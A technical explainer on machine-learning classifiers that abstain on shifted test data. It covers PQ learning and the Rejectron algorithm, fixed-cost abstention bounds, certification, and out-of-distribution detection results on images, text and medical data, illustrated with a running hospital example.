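The sum of the two rates is therefore about 0.9% at best. Ordinary learning with the same sample would have an error of around d/n, or 0.08%.

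The square root comes from the size of the target. If the target covers k numbers, rejecting them all gives a source rejection rate of about k/(8n), and labeling them all negative gives a target error of about d/k. As k grows, the rejection rate rises and the error falls. The learner does worst when the two are equal, which happens at k = √(8dn), and each is then √(d/(8n)).

Unlabeled data cannot help here. P and Q are fixed, so the learner could know both exactly and still not know which numbers are positive, because it lacks labels in the part of the source where the target is concentrated.

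This settles how the rate depends on d and n but leaves a large gap in the constants. For d = 8 and n = 10,000, Rejectron's guarantee limits the sum of the two rates to 77%, while the formal lower bound is 0.25%. The construction also uses a different P and Q for each n, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that a result with fixed distributions would be stronger. Bounds this far apart are a poor guide to choosing a threshold. A hospital can estimate its source rejection rate better from held-out scans, but it has no such check on its target error.

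The previous section's requirement that both samples be large comes from a second construction, in which an adversary fills the batch. The whole-number example does not show that a small batch is a problem, because the learner may already know Q.

Suppose the batch has 800 places and d is again 8, but the positives may now lie anywhere in the source. The adversary looks at 800 ordinary source inputs and picks 80 negatives that are missing from the training data. It adds four positives that are also missing, and puts nine copies of each of these 84 inputs in the batch. It fills the remaining 44 places with copies of a harmless input.

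The learner receives 84 unfamiliar numbers, each repeated nine times. If it rejects them all, it rejects 80 of the 800 ordinary inputs, or 10%. If it labels them negative, it makes 36 mistakes in a batch of 800, or 4.5%. More training data does not help in general, because however large the training sample is, some source is spread out enough to leave many numbers unseen. With m test inputs and n training inputs, the sum of the two rates can therefore be forced up to the order of √(d/min(m, n)).

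A similar rate appears when inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary can inject some of its own. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that over T inputs, any learner that does not know the source distribution has a combined error of order √T, even when the VC dimension is 1. Combined error is the number of mistakes plus the number of penalized abstentions. Knowing the distribution helps here, unlike in the whole-number example.

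### When no classifier fits both source and target

The guarantees so far assume that some classifier in the class labels every source and target input correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the case where the best available classifier disagrees with up to a fraction η of the labels. They prove that for any learner, however much data it has, there are cases where source rejection and target error add up to at least √(η/8).

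In an example with η = 2%, ten inputs each make up 1% of the source, and one easy input makes up the other 90%. All eleven are labeled negative in the source. The target is uniform over the ten, but one of them, chosen at random, now has a positive label. A classifier that labels only this input positive is wrong on 1% of the source and on none of the target.

The learner cannot identify that input. Rejecting all ten results in 10% source rejection, and labeling them all negative results in 10% target error. The general formula gives a slightly weaker lower bound of 5%. In this construction, one input has different labels in source and target, so covariate shift does not hold exactly, and the learner cannot detect the change from unlabeled data.

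Rejectron comes within a constant factor of the floor if it is given η in advance, but the constants make its guarantees weak unless η is very small. If η is 2% on both source and target, Rejectron guarantees only that the target error is at most 44% and the source rejection rate at most 80%, even with unlimited data. At η = 0.1%, the limits are about 9% and 18%.

Random labeling mistakes are easier to correct. If each label is flipped independently with some probability below one half, the learner can train a classifier on extra source data, use it to correct the labels, and then run Rejectron with its original guarantee. However, the extra sample must be very large, because its size grows with d·n², which is a billion for d = 10 and n = 10,000.

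Chandrasekaran and colleagues have since proved the sharpest known bound of this kind, for source distributions that satisfy certain conditions. Take the classifier with the lowest combined error on source and target, and let λ_source and λ_target be its two error rates. Let e_best be the lowest source error of any classifier in the class. If the hospital allows a source rejection rate of ρ, then

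target error ≤ λ_target + (λ_source + e_best)/ρ + ε.

Apart from ε, this has the same form as the ideal bound with Λ = 1/ρ. The predictor and the jointly best classifier can disagree on at most about a λ_source + e_best fraction of the source. Filtering the target can multiply this disagreement by at most about 1/ρ, and λ_target covers the jointly best classifier's own mistakes. If both source errors are 1% and ρ is 10%, the middle term is 20%. The ideal rule's bound gave 10% because it compared the predictor directly with the true labels.

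### Paying a fixed price for each abstention

A limit on source rejection does not account for the doctor's time that a hospital must pay for when the classifier abstains on new scans. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) penalizes rejection on the target directly, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, α for an abstention, and 0 for a correct answer.

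Suppose a doctor's reading costs a tenth as much as an error, so α = 0.1. In the hospital example, answering every scan has an average cost of 0.21. Rejecting viral pneumonia lowers the average to 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.05, and rejecting old scarring as well raises it to 0.066, so a threshold of 0.9 is the best in the table. If α were 0.6, the hospital would do better to answer everything, because even on viral pneumonia the predictor is wrong only half the time.

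A learner doesn't know the error rates on the target, so Kalai and Kanade choose the rejections by a *min-max* calculation:

1. Train the predictor on the labeled source inputs.
2. Consider every classifier in the class that fits all the training labels. The true labeling rule is one of them.
3. For each possible set of rejected test inputs, find the classifier among these that disagrees with the predictor on the most accepted inputs. Add the share of disagreements to α times the share of rejections. This is the highest cost that the set could turn out to have.
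4. Reject the set for which this highest cost is lowest.

In practice, their algorithm gives each test input a probability of rejection, which makes the minimization tractable for a learner with an ERM. Its expected cost is at most

α·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

The bound follows from a comparison with a hospital that knows P and Q. Wherever Q(x) is larger than P(x), this hospital abstains with probability 1 − P(x)/Q(x). It abstains on a share TV(P, Q) of the target, which accounts for the α·TV term. The target inputs it accepts are nowhere more common than they are in the source, so any classifier that fits the training labels will disagree with the predictor on no more of them than it would on a source sample. Standard learning theory bounds that disagreement by the remaining term, apart from a small allowance for approximate minimization. The min-max choice has the lowest worst-case cost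 of all possible choices, so its worst-case cost is no higher than this hospital's.

For d = 10, the learning term is 3.0% at n = 10,000 and 0.04% at n = 1,000,000. It shrinks about as fast as the error bound for learning without shift. With α = 0.1 and the hospital's distance of 0.39, the abstention term adds 3.9% at both values of n.

The distance can greatly overstate the need to abstain, as the mushroom example showed. Kalai and Kanade prove a sharper version of the bound that allows density ratios up to any k ≥ 1. The abstention term then counts only the excess of Q(x) over k·P(x), and the learning term grows by a factor of k. For the mushrooms, the distance is 0.91, but with k = 10 only the new species counts, so the excess is 0.1. If α = 0.2, d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the bound falls from 18.2% to 2.4%. The algorithm does not need k as an input.

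### Why the fixed price escapes the square root

The whole-number example is just as hard to learn, but the fixed-cost model scores it differently. The target covers only 800 of the 80,000 source numbers, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.99. At α = 0.1, the bound therefore allows a cost of 9.9%. A predictor from the class that answers everywhere makes at most eight false positives and eight false negatives, which costs at most 2%. PQ learning instead compares the learner with zero error and zero source rejection, and by that standard the same example forces a loss of order √(d/n). The faster rate applies only to the cost beyond α·TV, and α·TV may itself be large.

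The fixed-cost guarantee is nevertheless stronger, because it implies a PQ guarantee. Kalai and Kanade show this by mixing source inputs into the target until only a share λ = √(d/n) of the test inputs come from Q. They then set α at about λ, so that a percentage point of source rejection and a percentage point of target error add about the same amount to the cost. The mixed batch is within distance λ of the source, so the cost on it is at most about λ² + d/n, ignoring logarithms. Dividing by λ gives a bound of order √(d/n) on the expected sum of source rejection and target error. A PQ guarantee also implies a bound on the fixed cost, but a weaker one, with √(d/n) in place of d/n.

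The fixed-cost bound holds on average over possible batches, so a hospital's cost on a particular batch can be higher. Suppose half of Q's probability is on a single input that the source never produces. The number of times this input appears in a batch of n varies by about √n, and each occurrence adds to the learner's cost. Kalai and Kanade prove that, for any algorithm, the cost exceeds α·TV by at least α/√n with some constant probability. This excess is small in practice, at 0.1% for α = 0.1 and n = 10,000.

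The fixed price seems the better model for a hospital that can put a number on α. Source rejection remains useful when it cannot.

### Certifying the error among accepted inputs

Neither model guarantees that the system will answer a useful share of the target. A hospital might want the system to read at least half of its new scans and get at most 5% of those wrong. No method can guarantee this for every target, but a method can check whether it holds for a given target and withhold the certificate if it doesn't. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) work out how much data such a certificate requires if the density ratio never exceeds a known constant B. They point out that a system that answers almost nothing can satisfy a certificate that covers only the error among accepted inputs.

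The data requirement depends on how much room there is. Let β be the share of the target that the hospital wants answered, and let s be the difference between β and the largest share that any rule could answer within the error limit. Let κ be the amount by which the error rate of the last inputs to fit within that largest share exceeds the error limit. Up to constants and logarithms, the certificate takes

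β/(κs)² labeled source inputs and β/s² unlabeled target inputs.

The labeled inputs establish the error rate, and the unlabeled ones establish the share of inputs answered. For β = 0.5, s = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, this takes about 5,000 labeled and 200 unlabeled inputs. Halving s quadruples both numbers.

These figures assume that the hospital knows the density ratio of every input. If it knows only that the ratio is at most B, for some B of 2 or more, no amount of data is enough in general. Liu and colleagues prove this for a hospital that wants half of its inputs answered, with at most half of those answers wrong. At every sample size, there is a case where a rule could safely answer three quarters of the inputs, yet any valid procedure refuses at least half the time. Certification becomes possible again if the inputs fall into known groups, each with a constant density ratio, because the hospital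 then only has to estimate one ratio per group.

Even then, the method issues far fewer certificates when the ratios have to be estimated. Liu and colleagues tested it in 1,024 simulated settings. It issued certificates in 583 of them with the true ratios, but in only 8 with estimated ratios. Neither version issued a false certificate. A simpler method that plugged in its estimates without a formal guarantee broke its limits too often in 662 settings. The researchers also tried the certificate on a question-answering system moved from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, which covers news stories. The method issued no certificate, and a later check suggested that no rule under consideration could have answered the required share of questions within the error limit.

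## How well does it work on shifted test data?

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the plain distinguisher on EMNIST, a public dataset of small images of handwritten characters. They used eight lowercase letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) because EMNIST has more than 10,000 images of each. The source sample contained 7,000 images per letter, or 56,000 in all, and they set aside another 3,000 per letter for testing.

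They built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each consisted of the 24,000 fresh lowercase letters, and the other half was new:

- The natural test set added 3,000 capitals of each letter. The correct labels did not depend on case, so a capital A still counted as an a.
- The adversarial test set added repeated mistakes. The researchers ran a predictor on the fresh letters, took the first image of each letter that it misread, and made 3,000 copies. In each copy they changed the brightness of one pixel by at most 4 levels out of 256, which nobody would notice.

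The researchers tried a random forest of 100 trees and a small neural network for both the predictor and the distinguisher. On ordinary source letters, the forest misclassified 3.6% and the network 1.3%. They then varied the threshold and recorded how many source images were rejected and how often the predictor was wrong on the accepted target images.

On both test sets, some thresholds gave a low source rejection rate and a low error rate on accepted inputs. Most of the rejected images were capitals or copies. Goldwasser and colleagues give these results only as a plot, without exact values.

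A rough calculation shows how much rejection could help. If the forest misreads every copy, it is wrong on about 52% of the adversarial test set. If the distinguisher then rejects all the copies and none of the ordinary letters, the error among accepted inputs falls to the forest's usual 3.6%. The target error falls to 1.8%, since only half of the images are accepted.

The experiment was favorable to the method. None of the eight letters is like c or o, whose capitals have much the same shape as their lowercase forms. The researchers could also plot which thresholds work only because they knew the correct labels of the test images. A hospital would have to choose its threshold without those labels, for instance by calibrating on held-out source scans.

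### Why SelectiveNet failed on the repeated mistakes

For comparison, Goldwasser and colleagues ran SelectiveNet, a neural network from 2019 that learns to classify and to abstain at the same time. It learns both from source data alone. They set it to answer about 70% of inputs and obtained these results:

| Test data | Rejection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
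| Test set with capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Test set with repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well, rejecting about 71% of them if the 45.89% figure covers the whole test set. But it also rejected a fifth of the ordinary letters.

The 76.78% error rate probably describes only the altered half of the adversarial test set. The other half consisted of fresh letters, which SelectiveNet almost never misreads, so its error among accepted inputs on the whole set could not have exceeded about 48%. SelectiveNet still clearly failed on the altered copies, partly because it rejected hardly more of the adversarial test set than of the source. It was trained on source letters and accepted most of the copies as if they were ordinary letters it could read.

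Better training on the source data would not solve this problem, because SelectiveNet's rejection rule is fixed before the test set is available and so cannot account for the repetition.

The distinguisher learns from the test set, where copies of one letter make up a sixteenth of the images. The source contains almost nothing that resembles them. Even if one source image fell in the middle of the cluster, 3,000 of the 3,001 images there would come from the target, and the ideal score would be 0.9997. An attacker who knew about the distinguisher would choose less conspicuous images.

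### Training against stand-ins

Researchers in *out-of-distribution detection* have tested distinguishers on more varied data. In their tests, the target contains *outliers*, which usually belong to classes that the predictor has never seen. They commonly set the threshold to reject 5% of source inputs and report the miss rate, which is the share of outliers that the detector still accepts. A detector that scored inputs at random would have a miss rate of 95%.

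If an outlier belongs to none of the predictor's classes, the predictor cannot label it correctly, so rejecting it is always right. Tests on such outliers therefore do not penalize a distinguisher for rejecting shifted inputs that the predictor would have classified correctly.

Many detectors train against outliers chosen in advance, because the real ones are not yet available. The crudest choice is uniform noise, in which every pixel is random. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the ideal distinguisher between source images and uniform noise ranks inputs by their source density P(x), because noise has the same density everywhere. Rejecting low-density inputs was already known to work rather badly on images. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, since a classifier that learns to tell certain photographs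 from noise learns little about other photographs.

Real photographs make better stand-ins, but they can fail too. In one experiment, the source was CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and the stand-ins came from OpenImages, a large and varied collection. The distinguisher missed none of the OpenImages photographs in a separate test set and only 6% of a set of house-number images. But it missed 84% of the images in CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other classes. Rejecting images on which an ordinary predictor has low confidence requires no outliers, and it missed only 60% of the CIFAR-100 images.

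Bitterwolf and colleagues lowered the miss rate on CIFAR-100 to 59% by training the predictor and the distinguisher as one network and combining their scores. The average miss rate over seven kinds of outlier fell from 23% to 16%, and the miss rate on OpenImages rose only from zero to 0.7%.

A hospital that trains its distinguisher on this month's scans is in a situation like the OpenImages test, because the distinguisher has to catch the same kind of outliers it was trained on. If the hospital keeps using that distinguisher as the scans change, performance moves toward the CIFAR-100 result.

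### Training on unlabeled data from the target

A batch of real inputs contains the relevant outliers, but they are unlabeled and mixed with ordinary inputs. If only a tenth of the batch is new, nine tenths of the distinguisher's target class looks just like the source data. The ideal ranking stays the same, as the earlier argument about density ratios shows, but a distinguisher with limited data has a much weaker contrast to learn from.

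Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, therefore filter the batch first. Their method, SAL, works as follows:

1. Train the predictor on the labeled source images.
2. For each unlabeled image, take the predictor's own answer as the label and compute the gradient of the loss, which describes how the predictor's parameters would have to change to fit that image and label better.
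3. Subtract the average gradient of the source images, and find the direction in which the remaining gradients are largest overall.
4. Select the images whose gradients reach furthest along this direction as candidate outliers. The threshold can be set so that about 95% of source images would stay below it.
5. Train a distinguisher to separate the source images from the candidates.

Du and colleagues used 25,000 labeled CIFAR-100 images as the source. They mixed the other 25,000 training images with outliers from another dataset, which made up a tenth of the mixture. SAL missed an average of 1.88% of outliers across five outlier sets, which included house numbers, scenes and textures. The best of ten detectors that used only source data missed 42.81%.

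The filter was far less accurate than the final detector. With textures as the outliers, it missed 30% of them and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ordinary images. If a tenth of the batch is outliers, about a third of the candidates are ordinary images. The detector trained on the candidates still missed only 5.7% of the textures. The choice of filter does matter, though, because the average miss rate rose to 24% when Du and colleagues used an older gradient-based score instead.

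These miss rates make the benefit look larger than it would be in terms of target error. The predictor trained with SAL misreads about 26% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images. On a batch with one outlier in ten, it would be wrong on about 34% of all inputs if it answered everything. With SAL's rejections, the target error falls to about 23%, nearly all of it from mistakes on ordinary images. The best source-only detector would bring it to about 25%, because its predictor is slightly more accurate and only a tenth of the inputs are outliers. (Both estimates assume that the 5% of ordinary images that each detector rejects are of average difficulty.)

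### Comparisons from 2025

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with something close to the plain distinguisher. It trains one network on the source classes plus an extra class, "new", which it assigns to every unlabeled image. This label is right for real outliers, and the network learns it easily. Ordinary unlabeled images resemble source images with other labels, so the network keeps making large errors on them during training. *LoD* averages each image's loss over 100 passes through the data, splits the images into two clusters by this average, and treats the lower-loss cluster as outliers. A final detector then learns to separate these outliers from the source images.

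This avoids having to choose a threshold for the filter. Each training step uses three labeled source images for every unlabeled one, so that the correct labels outweigh the false ones.

They compared their method with SAL and with *Outlier Exposure*, which trains the predictor to spread its confidence evenly over all classes on outliers. For Outlier Exposure, they treated the whole unlabeled batch as outliers, without filtering. Bitterwolf and colleagues had shown that the ideal score for Outlier Exposure combines a distinguisher's score with the predictor's confidence, so the comparison gives some idea of what filtering adds. The table gives average miss rates. In the easier tests, the source is CIFAR-100 and the outliers come from other datasets. In the harder tests, the outliers are similar images from new classes.

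| Test | Outliers in the batch | Outlier Exposure | SAL | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 10% | 18.9% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Easier | 50% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Easier | 90% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Harder | 10% | 36.7% | 19.2% | 13.4% |
| Harder | 50% | 26.0% | 19.2% | 12.9% |
| Harder | 90% | 20.1% | 19.4% | 12.6% |

Outlier Exposure improves considerably as the share of outliers grows, as one would expect if the ordinary images in the batch were hurting its performance. The filtered methods change much less. In the harder tests with 90% outliers, SAL has almost no advantage over Outlier Exposure, presumably because there are few ordinary images to filter out. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of filtering, since the methods also differ in how they train and score. It would have been useful to test a plain distinguisher on the same batches.

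Results on the harder tests also vary widely around their averages. With six CIFAR-10 classes as the source, the other four as outliers, and outliers making up 10% of the batch, LoD missed 2.6% of the outliers. On TinyImageNet, which has many more classes, it missed 47.6%. Raising the share of outliers to 90% lowered this only to 45.2%, so a shortage of outliers in the batch does not seem to be the main difficulty.

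*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) uses a different filter. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the unlabeled images' gradients, which is less sensitive to extreme values than a mean, and repeatedly removes the images whose removal brings this median closest to the average source gradient. When outliers made up half of the batch, the detector missed 0.80% of them with CIFAR-10 as the source and 5.42% with CIFAR-100.

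Abbas and colleagues report that Medix beats all 20 methods in their comparison, but their main tables leave out SAL. Geng and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.40% for SAL on CIFAR-100 with the same share of outliers, well below Medix's 5.42%. Abbas and colleagues also chose their filter settings to maximize performance on outliers, which someone with only unlabeled data could not do. Their guarantee for the filter is of little use in this experiment too, because the bound would allow the filter to discard every ordinary image when half of the batch is outliers.

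### Text

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, compared training on real and synthetic outliers for text classification. They fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to classify texts as acceptable, unacceptable or outlier. One version trained on real outliers and another on outliers written by a larger language model. They gave the larger model a description of the kind of text to produce and, for outliers close to the source, examples of source texts. As baselines, they used four standard scores based on the outputs or internal activations of a model trained only on source texts.

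In the first four rows below, the source consists of online comments that the model checks for toxicity. In the last four, it consists of prompts and responses that the model checks for unethical content. The last column gives the lowest miss rate among the four scores.

| Outliers | Trained on real outliers | Trained on imitations | Best source-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
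| Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 80.8% |
| Movie reviews | 0.1% | 10.2% | 61.9% |
| Another toxicity dataset | 4.8% | 12.7% | 83.8% |
| Math problems | 0.2% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Other types of harm, first pair | 22.0% | 55.8% | 89.7% |
| Other types of harm, second pair | 50.6% | 66.4% | 91.7% |

Imitations are good enough when the outliers differ from the source as much as math problems differ from online comments. When the outliers are closer to the source, real examples help considerably. But even a detector trained on real outliers missed half of them when they came from the same dataset as the source and differed only in the type of harm (last row).

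A hospital or a website would be somewhat worse off than the second column suggests, because Abbas and colleagues gave the model outliers already marked as such, whereas a batch from the target mixes them with ordinary inputs. They call their setting ideal because real outliers are rarely available for training.

Combining everything in one model also reduced the model's accuracy on its original task. In the first pair of harm types, accuracy on source texts fell from 83.5% to 73.5% with real outliers and to 68.9% with imitations. A separate distinguisher avoids this loss because it leaves the predictor unchanged.

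### Medical data

Evidence from medicine is thinner, and most of it concerns related methods. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tests 24 *post-hoc* methods, which compute a score from an already trained predictor without further training, on tissue slides, endoscopy images and MRI scans. Based on its results, the methods that perform best on everyday photographs are likely to be poor choices for medical images. The low miss rates on CIFAR may therefore not carry over to medical images, although the tests do not focus on distinguishers trained on the target data.

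*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (November 2026) trains a distinguisher, but uses it to diagnose a shift rather than to reject inputs. The researchers wanted to know why a classifier behaved differently on a hospital's slides than on BRACS, the reference dataset of breast lesions. They trained a simple distinguisher to tell small patches of the hospital's slides from patches of BRACS slides, then measured its performance within each type of tissue. If it could easily tell them apart in every type, that would suggest a general cause, such as staining or scanning, rather than a particular disease.

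When cross-fitting, they kept all patches from one slide in the same part of the data, a useful precaution for hospitals. The distinguisher therefore never scored a patch after training on other patches from the same slide. If it had, it could have relied on features specific to that slide and made the two centers look easier to tell apart than they are.

*Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) comes closer to testing rejection. Flow cytometers measure the properties of individual cells in a sample. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the cells in each sample and flagged the classifier's prediction as unreliable if the sample's distribution was far from the training data. They made this decision for the sample as a whole, using a measured distance instead of a trained distinguisher.

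The method could flag samples measured with a changed panel because they were clearly different from the training data, but samples from a later period stayed close to it, and the classifier's errors on them were probably unrelated to their distance from the training data. The researchers tested a single classifier on one task, with data from one center, and picked the threshold that best separated the two curves they were comparing. They suggest combining the distance with quality checks and the classifier's confidence.

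## Why can a distinguisher miss inputs that ought to be rejected?

The hospital example used ideal scores. A trained distinguisher only approximates these scores, and some kinds of classifier cannot come close to them however much data they are trained on. Kalai and Kanade show this with four points in the plane.

Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The source is uniform over ±u, and the target is uniform over ±u and ±v. Each classifier in the class is a line through the origin that labels one side positive and the other negative. Suppose u is positive and −u is negative. A line that fits these labels can have v on either side, so the training data do not determine the label of v. Since −v always gets the opposite label to v, the line gets both right or both wrong. Its error on the target is either 0 or 1/2, and the learner cannot find out which. The learner should therefore reject ±v, but it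 has no reason to reject ±u.

With equal numbers of source and target samples, an ideal distinguisher would separate ±v from ±u, scoring them 1 and 1/3 respectively. But if the distinguisher is also a line through the origin, it puts u and −u on opposite sides, and does the same with v and −v. (A line exactly through one of the points is an exception, but the slightest noise in the data would remove it.) Whichever side it rejects, it rejects half of the source and half of the target, which is no better than rejecting at random.

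A line that doesn't pass through the origin can cut off v, but it leaves −v with the source points. No line can cut off both, because the segment between them crosses the segment between u and −u. Logistic regression, which fits a score that rises steadily in one direction, does no better. The four points are symmetric about the origin, so the best fit gives each a score of 0.5, and any threshold rejects all four points or none.

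Kalai and Kanade's remedy is to train separate distinguishers on the inputs that the predictor labels positive and those it labels negative. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, is described in the next section. The filter that Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in 2026 makes a similar split.

### A dense cluster near the boundary

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a more natural case than the four points. The classifiers are again straight lines, and the source contains positive and negative inputs on either side of a boundary. Some target inputs lie far from all the source data, so a linear distinguisher can catch them by drawing a line between the two. Other target inputs form a dense cluster close to the boundary, next to source inputs with negative labels. The whole cluster might be positive, because a slightly different line would fit the training labels just as well and put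 the cluster on the positive side. No line separates the cluster from the source data around it.

The same thing happens with a single measurement. Suppose a hospital classifies patients by a blood marker between 0 and 1, and the true label is positive for values above some cutoff. The hospital has 1,000 training values, spaced evenly from 0.001 to 1.000. Those up to 0.500 are negative, and the rest are positive. The true cutoff therefore lies between 0.500 and 0.501, and the predictor happens to label everything in this gap negative.

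Now suppose 30% of the target falls inside the gap. If the true cutoff is at the bottom of the gap, the predictor gets all of these patients wrong, although its source error is only 0.1%. A distinguisher that is also a cutoff can reject these patients only by rejecting everyone above them or everyone below them as well, and either choice rejects half of the source. Rejecting only the gap would reject 0.1% of the source.

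### Too simple or too flexible

A more flexible distinguisher can catch some of the inputs that a simpler one misses. A decision tree, for example, can reject a narrow interval, and can separate ±u from ±v by checking whether the second coordinate is far from zero. The random forest and the neural network in the handwritten-letter experiment were flexible enough to find the clusters of copied images.

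A flexible enough distinguisher can separate any two finite samples, even if they come from the same distribution. An extreme example is a lookup table that rejects every input except exact copies of the source inputs it was trained on. It makes no mistakes on the pooled sample as long as no target input duplicates a source input, but it rejects almost all fresh source inputs.

Learning theory gives a rough idea of where the trouble starts. Suppose a distinguisher comes from a class of VC dimension D and rejects none of its n source training inputs. By a standard bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ its source rejection rate is at most

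(2/n) · (D·log₂(2n) + log₂(2/δ)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3% if D is 10 and 29% if D is 100. Once D reaches about 350, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Neural networks often do much better than such bounds suggest, but a hospital would have to check this on held-out source inputs.

Calibrating on held-out source inputs keeps an overfitted distinguisher from rejecting too much of the source. But if the distinguisher has only memorized its training inputs, its scores on new inputs are little better than the random scores discussed earlier, so it accepts nearly all the inputs that the hospital needed to reject. After calibration, a distinguisher that is too flexible fails in the same way as one that is too simple, by accepting inputs it should reject.

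Even a flexible distinguisher can miss inputs that ought to be rejected. The text detector that missed half of the harmful texts of an unfamiliar type was a language model with 13 billion parameters.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the class of possible labeling rules to determine what the distinguisher must be able to express, which is better than choosing a medium flexibility and hoping it works. An input needs rejecting only if two classifiers that both fit the training data could label it differently. For lines through the origin, the region where two classifiers disagree is a pair of opposite wedges, which can contain ±v and leave out ±u. For cutoffs, the region is an interval, which can fit inside the gap. Both of their algorithms build the rejected region from such regions of disagreement.

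### How Rejectron works

Rejectron takes n labeled source inputs, a batch of n unlabeled target inputs and a tolerance ε. It assumes that the true labeling rule f belongs to a known class C.

1. Train the predictor h on the labeled source inputs with an ERM. Since f is in C, some classifier fits all the labels, so h fits them too. Accept every input to begin with.
2. Look for a classifier c in C that agrees with h on the source sample but disagrees with it on as many accepted target inputs as possible. More exactly, maximize

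   score(c) = (share of the batch that is accepted and on which c and h disagree) − Λ × (share of the source sample on which they disagree),

   where the weight Λ is n + 1.
3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Because of the weight, a single source input on which c and h disagree lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, while disagreeing on the entire batch raises it by only 1. The classifier with the highest score therefore always agrees with h on the whole source sample, so Rejectron never rejects an input it was trained on.

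The hospital stores h and the classifiers from step 2 instead of the rejected region, which may be infinite. When a new scan arrives, the hospital runs all of these and gives h's answer only if they agree.

### Finding the classifier with one ERM call

Goldwasser and colleagues turn step 2 into ordinary training. They build an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each source input, labeled as h labels it, and one copy of each accepted target input, given the opposite of h's label. They then use the ERM to find the classifier with the fewest errors on this data set.

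A classifier makes n + 1 errors for each source input on which it disagrees with h, and one error for each accepted target input on which it agrees with h. Its total number of errors is therefore

(number of accepted target inputs) − n × score(c),

so the classifier with the fewest errors has the highest score.

Suppose the source sample contains u and −u twice each, and the batch contains each of the four points once. Then n = 4, and each source input appears five times in the artificial data. Suppose also that h labels u and v positive. The table shows how many errors each of these classifiers makes: h, a classifier c that differs from h only on ±v, and the opposite of h.

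| Input | Copies and label | Errors of h | Errors of c | Errors of the opposite of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u from the source | 10, positive | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| −u from the source | 10, negative | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| u from the target | 1, negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −u from the target | 1, positive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v from the target | 1, negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −v from the target | 1, positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
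| Total | | 4 | 2 | 20 |

The ERM returns c, whose score is (4 − 2)/4 = 1/2, and Rejectron rejects ±v. Only ±u remain in the next round's batch, and no classifier that fits the source disagrees with h on them. The highest score is therefore zero, so Rejectron stops, having rejected exactly the right points.

With n = 10,000, the artificial data set would have about 100 million entries, although a learner that accepts weighted examples needs at most 20,000. A harder problem is that many of the labels contradict one another. In the table, u appears ten times as positive and once as negative, so no classifier can fit every label. Finding the classifier that fits contradictory labels best is much harder in general than fitting consistent ones, which is one reason to look for algorithms that need less computation.

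### Why Rejectron leaves few errors

Each round before the last rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds. With ε = 5%, Rejectron uses at most 19 classifiers besides h.

The true labeling rule f is in C and, like h, fits the training labels, so f and h agree on the whole source sample. The score of f is therefore exactly the share of the batch that h accepts and gets wrong. When Rejectron stops, no classifier in C, including f, scores above ε, so the target error on the batch is at most ε.

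The learner doesn't need to identify f, as long as f is available in every round. If h were still making many mistakes on accepted inputs, f would have had a high score, and Rejectron would have continued with f or another classifier that scored at least as well. This part of the argument doesn't use probability and holds for any batch.

Low source rejection depends on chance. Rejectron rejects none of its training inputs, but neither does the lookup table, so this alone doesn't ensure that it rejects few fresh source inputs. Suppose 2n source inputs are drawn and split at random into a training half and a fresh half. If a fixed region contains s of them, Rejectron can reject that region only if all s land in the fresh half, which has probability at most 2^(−s).

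The next step is to count the regions. A class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways, so T + 1 classifiers, including h, can produce at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) different patterns of rejection. For d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and ε = 5%, this is about 2^4186. Multiplying it by 2^(−s) gives a small number once s is a little above 4,186. With 95% probability, Rejectron therefore rejects no more than about 4,200 of a million fresh source inputs, or 0.42%. This argument doesn't limit how many the lookup table rejects, because the table can produce every possible pattern of rejection.

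A similar counting argument extends the bound on target error from the batch to future target inputs, where the bound becomes 2ε. These arguments and the 1/ε limit on rounds together give the rates in the section on source rejection.

### When no classifier fits the training labels

The weight n + 1 is too high when the labels are imperfect. If f and h each disagree with up to 2% of the source labels, they may disagree with each other on up to 4% of the source. The penalty would then lower f's score so much that f would no longer be a serious candidate, and the proof would fail.

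Goldwasser and colleagues lower the weight Λ so that the penalty does not rule out f. For label errors of 2% and unlimited data, their formula gives Λ = 2.5. The penalty for f is then at most 2.5 × 4%, or 10%. The target error on the batch can therefore exceed ε by up to 12 percentage points, 10 from the penalty and 2 from the target labels that f gets wrong.

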